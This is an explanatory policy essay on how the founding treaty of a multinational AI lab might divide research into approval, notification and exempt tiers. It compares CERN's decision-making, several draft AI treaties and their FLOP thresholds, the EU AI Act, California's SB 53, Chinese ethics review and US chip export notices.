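# Approval, Notification and Exemption: Keeping Routine Research Moving in a Multinational AI Lab

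## What are approval, notification and exemption in a joint AI lab?

A joint AI lab is one that several governments own or oversee together to work on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. The idea is still mainly a proposal. Any treaty founding such a lab would have to settle which activities need the governments' approval, which the lab need only notify them of, and which are exempt from both requirements. Regulators in other fields, including merger control, export control and nuclear safety, have long sorted activities this way. Plans for a joint lab cover the matter in much less detail, and no published plan seems to sort the lab's internal work into all three groups.

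A governing council and the lab's management would share the decisions. In the council, member governments vote on the matters they have reserved for themselves. Management, meaning the director and staff, runs the lab day to day under authority the governments have delegated.

Suppose three projects start at a joint AI lab on the same Monday. One team launches a frontier training run that will occupy most of the lab's chips for four months. Another takes a model the lab finished last year and spends three days fine-tuning it to find faults in software. Two researchers search a copy of an old, small model for the part that adds numbers.

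A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers work through large amounts of data and adjust the weights little by little until the model performs better. Post-training is any further training after the first large run. It includes fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good results. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network. Interpretability, the field of the two researchers with the old model, is research into how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

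People usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) and about five gigawatts of power.

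### The three tiers

The three tiers determine who must know of a project and who must agree to it. Activities in the approval tier may not start until the governing council, or a body it names, consents. Activities in the notification tier don't need consent, but the lab must report them, and the treaty can require the report before, at or after the start. Governments have time to object if they receive the report two weeks before the start, but have only a record of the activity if they receive it a month after. Activities in the exempt tier need neither consent nor an individual report.

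Most readers would probably put the frontier run in the approval tier and the search for the adding circuit in the exempt tier. The fine-tuning job is harder to place because it uses few chips for a short time but may leave the lab with a model much better at attacking software than the one the council last heard about.

Treaty drafters can draw the lines between tiers by size or by kind of activity. In AI, a line by size is normally a compute threshold, the amount of computing at which a rule begins to apply. Lawyers call activity too small to be worth regulating de minimis. Belfield made the standard case for compute thresholds. He conceded that regulating dangerous capabilities directly would be better targeted, but argued that developers often discover what a system can do only after training it, so governments need something they can measure beforehand. A threshold also spares low-risk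 training runs. His case depends on capability continuing to grow with computing, and he warned that large improvements in algorithms would weaken it.

A carve-out exempts a kind of activity, such as all interpretability work, regardless of how much computing it uses. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a carve-out can take the purpose of the work into account, but it also gives every team a reason to describe its project as exempt work. Drafters can combine the two methods by exempting interpretability work only up to a set amount of computing.

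An exemption from review is also different from an exemption from the rules. A project exempt from review skips the form and the wait, but its staff must still follow the lab's rules on security, record-keeping and who may copy the weights. A project exempt from the rules has none of these obligations. A loosely worded clause, such as one saying that an article "does not apply" to small experiments, could mean either. An inspector who arrives six months later can ask whether the team kept the weights secure if the project was exempt only from review, but not if it was exempt from the rules.

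### What the plans for a joint lab leave to management

The most concrete plan for a joint lab is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental satellite organisation, and describes it as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote in proportion to their ownership shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent, could decide them alone. A few major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need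 two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development. Individual experiments are not among the major decisions, so they would fall either to the contractor or to a vote that one member controls, and Forethought does not say which. Its only explicit approval rule for training would require members to get the project's permission for any run they do outside the project above 10²⁷ FLOP.

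*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a public institution costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its initial members would be EU and EEA states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The member countries would keep ultimate control through a Member Representative Board, and two independent expert boards would give guidance, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Programme Directors would have wide freedom to choose and fund research, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Interpretability is among the institution's core subjects, so much of the work that an exemption might cover would be the lab's ordinary research. The separate board for scaling suggests that turning a promising method into a large system would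 attract more scrutiny than the research before it.

Belfield's plan is a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies. He considered giving each state a veto, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by money, but concluded that each option risked either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expected the US government to decide, with allies and companies "notified or consulted". Their influence would come from negotiating terms before joining, raising objections and threatening to leave. Even a frontier training run would fall in the notification tier for every government except the American one. Belfield expected that the project would have to tell participants when a run would take place, how long it would last, how much computing it would use and which datasets it would train on.

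He also described how a rule can move between tiers, though he was discussing national regulation of companies. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

### How CERN divides the decisions

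The governments that belong to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, control it without choosing its experiments. Under its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971), a Council of member-state delegates determines policy, approves programmes of activities and adopts the budget. These programmes are very large. One listed in the Convention is the construction and operation of a laboratory around an accelerator of about 300 gigaelectronvolts. Adding a programme of this kind, or changing a programme's definition, requires the votes of two-thirds of all member states. The Council also appoints a Director-General as chief executive. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and the member states have agreed not to try to influence them.

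Experiments follow a different process, set out in CERN's General Conditions of 2020, which are annexed to a draft of CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Detector Research and Development n (DRDn) Collaboration* (2024). Interested institutions write a proposal, a committee of experts considers its scientific interest, feasibility and cost in resources and makes a recommendation, and the Research Board then decides. CERN's *Research Board* web page describes the same division of labour and still links to the 2020 conditions. According to CERN's archives, the board has made the final decisions on the experimental programme since 1976.

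No government delegate sits on CERN's Research Board. CERN's *Membership Criteria* page lists the Director-General as chair, along with the directors, department heads, committee chairs, accelerator coordinators and a staff representative. The Convention's articles on the Council and the Director-General don't mention the Board, so its authority seems to rest on delegation and internal rules. These are easier to change than a treaty, but member states are also more likely to miss the changes.

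At CERN, therefore, only programmes, budgets and similar matters need the governments' consent. A single experiment still needs management's approval, and so would a project in the exempt tier at a joint AI lab. CERN's governments mostly receive information about many experiments at once. The Director-General submits an annual report to the Council, and the chairs of three experiment committees attend the Scientific Policy Committee, which the Convention requires the Council to set up. CERN's 2026 calendar lists a Research Board meeting on 2 December and a Scientific Policy Committee meeting on 7 and 8 December.

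CERN also uses a size threshold internally. Physicists often need a few days of particle beam to test a prototype detector. Yavuz Esen (2026), in *CERN Beamlines and Experiment Facilities*, explained that a physics coordinator can directly grant up to one week on the Super Proton Synchrotron or two weeks on the smaller Proton Synchrotron, while longer requests need a committee's recommendation. The rule is at least thirty years old, since Foà (1995), in *Guidelines for the use of SPS and PS test beams*, set the limits at seven days and two weeks per year and left allocation within them to the coordinator's discretion. Because those limits were annual, a team could not avoid them by splitting a three-week request into three one-week requests. Lawyers call this an aggregation rule, which adds related activities together before comparing them with the threshold. Yavuz Esen gave the limits without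 the words "per year", so it is unclear whether coordinators still add requests up. They may receive few requests for now, since Alexaki, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *CERN Beamlines and facilities*, expected a long shutdown to stop the beams from 31 August 2026 until 2029.

At CERN, experiments of under three weeks are exempt from committee review but must still follow the safety rules. *The AD, PS and SPS Users Page*, last updated in July 2026, requires their teams to file a safety form at least a week before an inspection visit and bars them from operating without clearance. CERN also grants a partial exemption from its rules to "Recognised Experiments", which physicists create and mostly carry out elsewhere. The General Conditions on memoranda, intellectual property and publication do not apply to these experiments, but the safety conditions do.

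It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. CERN may not do work for military requirements and must make its results public. Belfield called this a serious disanalogy with frontier AI, which has military uses and attracts spies. CERN's committees consider whether an experiment is interesting and feasible, but seldom have to consider whether its results would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A joint AI lab would have to consider that even for some small projects.

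### Two opposing worries

One worry is that governments will lose sight of dangerous work. They would certainly notice a four-month training run, but they might not notice what happens to the model afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations observed in its blueprint that much of the advance in AI now comes from reinforcement learning in post-training and from techniques that developers apply when a model is in use. Belfield wanted monitoring of the licensed organisations that would receive a joint project's model, partly to prevent fine-tuning that gives it dangerous capabilities. Such fine-tuning could also happen inside the lab. Members may also distrust each other. Forethought would give every founding member's leadership access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project. Governments that want kill switches will not readily agree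 to a broad category of unreported work.

The opposite worry is that researchers will have to wait for diplomats to approve harmless work. The CERN Council typically meets four times a year, according to Cernipedia's *CERN Council*. If a joint lab's council met as often, at even intervals, a request would wait about six weeks on average for a vote. That delay is tolerable for a four-month training run, especially as Belfield reckoned that a company carries out such runs only once or twice a year. For a study that takes two people a week, the delay would be several times as long as the work. The Centre for Future Generations warned against "bureaucratic bottlenecks" for this reason, and Forethought listed bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, since it could let competitors pull ahead or lead to incompetent handling of the AI. Waiting for approval would also delay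 the evaluations and interpretability studies that governments rely on to learn whether a model is safe.

The frontier run and the adding circuit are easy cases. Frontier runs are rare enough for a council to vote on, and the adding circuit is hard to imagine as a threat. The weekday fine-tuning job is harder because a lab might start dozens like it in a month, too many for a council to vote on, and any one of them could change what the model can do.

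## Where do current AI proposals and laws draw the lines?

Most published rules for frontier AI set limits for states and companies, usually in FLOP, and leave the work inside a joint lab to whoever runs it. Anyone drafting a joint lab's founding treaty would therefore have to adapt rules written for other settings. The most detailed source is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would forbid most of what a joint lab is for. It aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until the dangers are under control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

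Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General whom the council appoints. Either council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

### How the MIRI draft sorts training runs

Article IV would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a report and written approval before it starts. Below 10²² FLOP, states and the companies under their jurisdiction could train "without oversight or approval". By Belfield's estimates, GPT-2 would be exempt and GPT-4 would be at 20 times the ban threshold.

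Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They set the ban slightly below the computing used to train near-frontier models of mid-2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because they expected better algorithms to make models of any given size more capable. They set the lower line high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A large lab running 100,000 H100s at the same efficiency would reach 10²² FLOP in less than two minutes and 10²⁴ in under three hours. A joint lab that copied the figures unchanged would have to seek consent for, or abandon, almost every substantial training job.

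For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. Staff of the Technical Body could examine this material under supervision, with a log of what they viewed, and could refuse the run if they did not get enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could withhold approval or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their answer, so a run could wait indefinitely. During training, the Technical Body could ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

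The inspectors would also check that the code used only methods on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. A developer with an unlisted method would have to wait until the Technical Body changed the list, however harmless the method seemed. The whitelist makes approval faster and more predictable for familiar work, and inspectors don't have to judge new techniques on the spot. Requiring whitelisted methods for all large runs would suit a joint lab poorly, since much of its purpose would be to try new methods. The lab could still use a whitelist to decide which runs get a quick answer.

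Only one clause in Article IV works like a notification tier. Engineers often adjust a training run after it starts, so the Technical Body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it. Elsewhere the article has no range of compute where a report alone is enough, because the duty to report and the need for approval both begin at 10²² FLOP. A joint lab's council could copy the modification clause by approving a four-month run together with a list of permitted changes, and management would then tell the council which changes it had made.

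Scher and colleagues would also use notification without a consent requirement as a step towards the full treaty. In the staged route they sketch in an appendix, the United States and China would first exchange information, then notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds, and only after that introduce bans. Belfield expected national regulation to tighten in a similar order.

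### Post-training, carve-outs and emergency changes

The draft separately bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so no treaty could stop people from using these models, but a limit on post-training could keep people from changing them greatly. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

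The three-day fine-tuning job to find faults in software could fall in any of the draft's bands, depending on how many chips it uses. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 needs about 117 days to perform 10²² FLOP. On 16 chips, the job would use about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and need no approval. On 100 chips, it would use about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and need both inspectors' approval. On 1,000 chips, it would use about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP and be banned. Yet the smallest job might make the model much better at attacking software, and the largest might achieve little.

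A team could also avoid review by splitting its work. Article IV applies its limits to each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A team with 100 chips could replace its three-day job with three one-day jobs of about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and all three would be exempt. The drafters did guard against a similar trick with hardware. Article V requires states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility, and it forbids them to move smaller groups between sites to defeat the monitoring.

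The chip rules also affect what "exempt" would mean at a joint lab. All the lab's large clusters would be in declared facilities, where Article VII provides for continuous checks on how the chips are used. These could include cameras, resident inspectors, declarations of each workload and reruns to verify those declarations. A small training run there would need no approval, but inspectors might still see it. Article IV provides for freedom from oversight below 10²² FLOP, and the draft does not explain how this fits with the monitoring in Article VII.

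Carve-outs could place a run under lighter rules. The Technical Body could authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, subject to the council members' vetoes. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. In both cases the authorities would still know about the run. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so an ordinary evaluation, which tests a finished model without changing them, would seldom need a carve-out. The carve-out for safety evaluations matters mainly for those that involve further training, such as fine-tuning a model to see how dangerous it could become.

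The Director-General could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either member could block that approval. The same power covers the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. If someone discovered that small runs had become dangerous, the exempt band could shrink within a day, and researchers could find that work they planned as exempt now needs consent. Article IV also requires states to report and halt any run they discover above the thresholds, with no exception for a run that was below them when it began. A joint lab that adopted the power would probably want such an exception.

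The Technical Body could test models from declared training runs to learn how capable a model a given amount of computing now produces, and use the results to decide whether to move the lines. But developers do not declare runs below 10²² FLOP, so it would have the least evidence about exempt runs, where it most needs to know whether the exemption is still safe.

### How a ban by subject catches small experiments

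Article VIII restricts research by subject, regardless of how much computing it uses. The restricted subjects include training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computing needed to build it. They also include methods for training across scattered sites, which would make monitoring harder, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

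A division of the Technical Body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

Suppose two researchers test a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, on a small model using 10²⁰ FLOP. Article IV does not apply to them, because it requires approval only from 10²² FLOP. But if the optimiser makes training much more efficient, Article VIII covers their work and may prohibit it.

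Scher and colleagues justified this second set of rules with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and models as capable as those the treaty now bans would fit within its exemption. They also cited an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Since researchers can test many such ideas on small models, an exemption for small experiments would also exempt much of the research that makes limits on large models obsolete.

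The rule depends on a result, and the two researchers may not know whether their optimiser is a major advance until they have run the experiment. Under the draft, researchers and organisations could ask the division in advance where the boundary lies, and each state would provide a secure channel for reporting and containing accidental restricted discoveries. Because small experiments leave little trace in computing records, the draft relies on people for verification. Its methods include interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors from the United States and China inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues thought this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

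In a joint lab, this kind of rule would serve a different purpose. The governments would want the lab to improve algorithms, so banning that research would be self-defeating. But they might want to know about a discovery that makes powerful AI much cheaper, even if it came from a study too small to need a notice. A duty to report surprising results would cover such discoveries without requiring a form for every small experiment.

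### What "Intelsat for AGI" reserves for governments

Forethought's plan comes closer to a lab's internal constitution, because it lists the decisions that member governments would keep for themselves. Its draft treaty names nine major decisions:

- which company develops the AI;
- what limits apply to the document that sets out the AI's values and behaviour, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person;
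- when to deploy a model;
- when to release a model's weights;
- whether to pass intellectual property rights to private companies;
- whether to exclude a willing applicant from membership;
- whether a non-member is in good standing, and so entitled to benefits such as a share of profits;
- amendments to the treaty;
- enforcement of the project's agreements.

The reserved decisions mostly concern who belongs to the project, who does the work, and when the project releases its products. The list includes neither training runs nor individual experiments, so even a frontier training run would need at most a simple majority, which the United States already holds. If votes followed the planned equity exactly, the United States and the other founding members would together hold 67 percent, barely enough to pass a major decision.

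Another clause in the draft treaty could matter more for experiments. It would require AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which members would adopt by a two-thirds vote. AI companies use this name for policies that tie further development to safety tests and protective measures. Governments could write the boundaries between approval, notification and exemption into such a policy, and then vote on the rules once instead of on each project. Forethought did not describe what the policy would contain.

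The plan's 10²⁷ FLOP rule for training outside the project would also require members to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the figure as algorithms improved. It is 100,000 times higher than the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. It would not help sort work inside the lab, because even on 1,000 chips, the three-day fine-tuning job would use only about 1/4,000 of that amount.

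### Why the thresholds differ so much

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI through its hardware. Four specify compute thresholds, while the other four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold.

Besides the MIRI draft, three proposals include figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button" that would prevent dangerously powerful training runs by restricting access to computing. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a licensing system. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) argues for closing off AGI and superintelligence while continuing to develop AI that people can control.

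| Proposal | Training banned above | Lower line | What the lower line triggers | Rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Report and written approval | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence | Licence for changes that increase capability, whatever their size |
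| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Report of the computing used | No separate figure |

Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the lower lines under one heading, "regulated", and described them as monitoring in the MIRI draft and licensing in the other two. That heading covers both consent and notice, since the MIRI draft requires written approval as well as monitoring at its lower line, while Aguirre's line is a duty to report. In *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes that companies report the total FLOP used to train and operate any model above 10²⁵, at first as good-faith estimates every quarter. Licensing would depend instead on a system's abilities, with requirements ranging from notification for the least capable systems to quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before development of the most capable could begin. This is one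 of the few proposals that place notice and prior consent on a single scale, though the scale is for regulating companies.

The table also shows two ways of treating post-training. The MIRI draft uses a FLOP count. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, so the three-day fine-tuning job would need one even on 16 chips. Their rule is closer to what governments worry about, but it requires developers to predict the effect of a change before making it. Belfield argued for compute thresholds because capability is difficult to predict.

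The proposed limits differ partly because they are meant to prevent different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence now, with a safety margin, so they set their ban below the level of leading models. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing for the powerful systems beneath it. He recognised that advances in hardware and algorithms might eventually require a lower cap.

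Treaty proposers also had no agreed measurement of danger from which to derive a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in earlier treaty proposals. Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the lowest in 2023 as the point where regulation would begin. Miotti's team later proposed starting regulation at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher, with a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP.

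A higher threshold, however, is easier to enforce. Rivals who sign a treaty must be able to find each other's hidden chips, and a lower threshold means searching for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites can still mostly detect a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. They acknowledged that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

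A joint lab would largely avoid this problem. Its member governments already know where its chips are and can require the lab to log every job on them. Koopmanschap and Barten found that checking the use of known chips remains workable as thresholds fall, although the cost rises. Governments can therefore set a lower reporting line inside a joint lab than they could enforce worldwide, as long as the lab has no undeclared chips. The main limit on how low they can set it is the time staff and delegates spend on the reports.

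Some proposals use compute or risk thresholds to define which work only a joint lab may do. Scholefield and colleagues described a plan by Tolga Bilge in which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil proposed reserving training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues preferred to reserve development above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international lab, and to prohibit it above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards exist. These thresholds determine where a lab's monopoly begins and where its work must stop, but the lab's managers and governing council would still have to decide which projects between those limits need a vote.

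Miotti and Wasil proposed a meeting at least once a year to revise their figures, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggested revisions as often as every couple of months. A governing council that met only quarterly, as CERN's typically does, could not keep up with the faster schedule unless it delegated the power to make revisions.

### What laws already exempt

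Laws on AI require far less than these treaties would. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider can continue training without waiting for an answer. It can also argue that its model is an exception. The Commission has a call-in power, because it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

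Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes most research through two provisions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Excluded research is exempt from the Act's rules as well as from review, but must still comply with other EU law.

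Neither exclusion depends on size. A model that used 10²⁶ FLOP and never left the lab could be excluded, while a much smaller model that the lab sold would not be. That makes sense for a law about products but fits a joint lab badly, because some of the risks that worry member governments, such as theft of the weights or misuse by one member, arise before any release. The Article 2(8) exclusion might also end without any release, because under the Act an organisation can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use. This might happen if the lab began using its fine-tuned model to check its own software every day.

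The EU's fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models each year as training compute grows. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, noted that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about twenty months. He cited a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

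Ansari also compared the EU law with a 2023 American executive order that required companies to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on companies' own figures. No jurisdiction he examined had an independent technical way to confirm that a company had disclosed every relevant run and had not used fine-tuning to avoid the threshold. A joint lab could verify its own records better, since its owners would also be its regulators.

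California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to a notification tier for internal work. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike Article IV of the MIRI draft, it has an aggregation rule, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose in writing, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

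The Californian report covers the risks of a whole period and does not list individual projects, so a small evaluation would appear in it only if the results changed the developer's view of the danger. Developers do not need state approval before starting work. This puts little burden on researchers, but it relies on the developer to judge which findings matter, and a dangerous skill that a model gained in a three-day job might not be reported for three months. For urgent cases, SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

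The RAISE Act bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 used a different kind of exemption. It did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. It also transferred the developer's duties to anyone who acquired the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model from a seller who kept none. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording illustrates a drafting technique but is not a reliable guide to the final statute. An exemption for institutions would do little for a joint lab, because the same institution would do both harmless and dangerous work. The transfer rule is more useful, because a member government or contractor could take a model out of the lab after an exempt project.

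China regulates more of the research itself. Its trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require review of research that raises ethical risks, including some AI research, normally by the institution's own committee. A simplified procedure, in which the committee's chair appoints at least two members to decide, covers work of no more than minimal risk, minor changes to approved plans that don't increase the risk, and follow-up reviews of work that has not changed much. Projects on a government list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes some highly autonomous decision systems and algorithms that can influence public opinion. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of similar measures for AI, which kept the ordinary, simplified and expert procedures.

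The Chinese measures still require consent for low-risk work within their scope, but a small group inside the institution can give it. CERN's physics coordinators have a similar power over short requests for beam time. A joint lab could use the same arrangement for the three-day fine-tuning job. Two or three qualified staff would review it within a day or so, and only kinds of work that the governing council had listed in advance would need the council's consent. The arrangement's success would depend on how well the council drew up the list and whether the reviewers could refuse a colleague's project.

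## How do export controls separate giving notice from getting permission?

American export controls already use all three tiers, but for shipments of goods and technology rather than research projects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. Its rules for AI chips include a notice procedure for chips whose sales BIS wanted to monitor without requiring a full licence application for each one. BIS has rewritten these rules almost every year since 2022, so they provide some evidence of what happens when a government decides it has exempted too much.

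### Four questions before a shipment

An exporter has to answer four questions in order:

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover goods, software and technology that are in the United States or of American origin, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology.
2. Does this shipment need a licence? The answer depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, the Commerce Control List, and most everyday goods are not on it.
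3. Does a licence exception apply? An exception is a standing permission, which BIS publishes in advance, for shipments that meet its conditions.
4. Does a general restriction cancel the exception? Section 740.2 restricts all exceptions, and part 746 removes them for countries under embargo or heavy sanctions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) gave Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria as examples.

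A company may be shipping without a licence because the regulations do not cover its product, because the product needs no licence for that destination, or because an exception applies. Each exception has conditions, and a company that breaks any of them has made an unlicensed export.

### Two exceptions for the same chips

Section 740.8 contains two exceptions for AI chips, which differ mainly in whether the exporter must notify BIS beforehand. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could escape the limits by splitting one powerful processor into several small ones.

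BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out a stricter and a milder category of chip. The stricter category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. The milder category covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

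Section 740.8, BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, applies both exceptions to chips in the milder category. It also applies them to chips in the stricter category that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful graphics cards for games. Eligibility therefore depends partly on a chip's performance and partly on its purpose.

Notified Advanced Computing requires notice for exports to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires notice for exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, wherever the companies operate. Advanced Computing Authorized covers exports to other countries that raise US national security or missile concerns, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, and requires no notice.

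A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 3.7 falls in the milder category, which requires a licence for China and Vietnam but generally not for Germany. The exporter can send it to Vietnam under the licence exception Advanced Computing Authorized, and to China under the exception Notified Advanced Computing after giving notice. If the Chinese buyer is a military body, another part of the regulations requires a licence and the exception no longer applies.

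Even under the exception that requires no notice, the exporter needs a written purchase order for every shipment except commercial samples. The title of a BIS bulletin, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*, also shows that BIS has a separate licence code for shipments that need no notice, so they can be counted. A gap remains after export, however, because Advanced Computing Authorized also covers transfers inside China. The first buyer can pass a chip to a second without a new notice, unless some other restriction applies.

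### What BIS can do in the 25 days

The exporter must file the notice at least 25 calendar days before shipping, through the online system that BIS uses for licence applications. The notice identifies the parties and gives the quantity and value of the goods, and the chip's TPP and performance density. It must also include a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip, so that BIS can check that a data-centre chip from the stricter category has not been passed off as something else.

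During the 25 days, BIS can tell the exporter that the shipment needs a licence. An exporter that has heard nothing still cannot ship until it checks BIS's tracking system on the twenty-fifth day, which shows either a confirmation number for its customs filing or an instruction to apply for a licence. The 25-day count pauses during a government shutdown, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, or a computer failure lasting several days, so the 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025 would have added six weeks to the wait on any pending notice.

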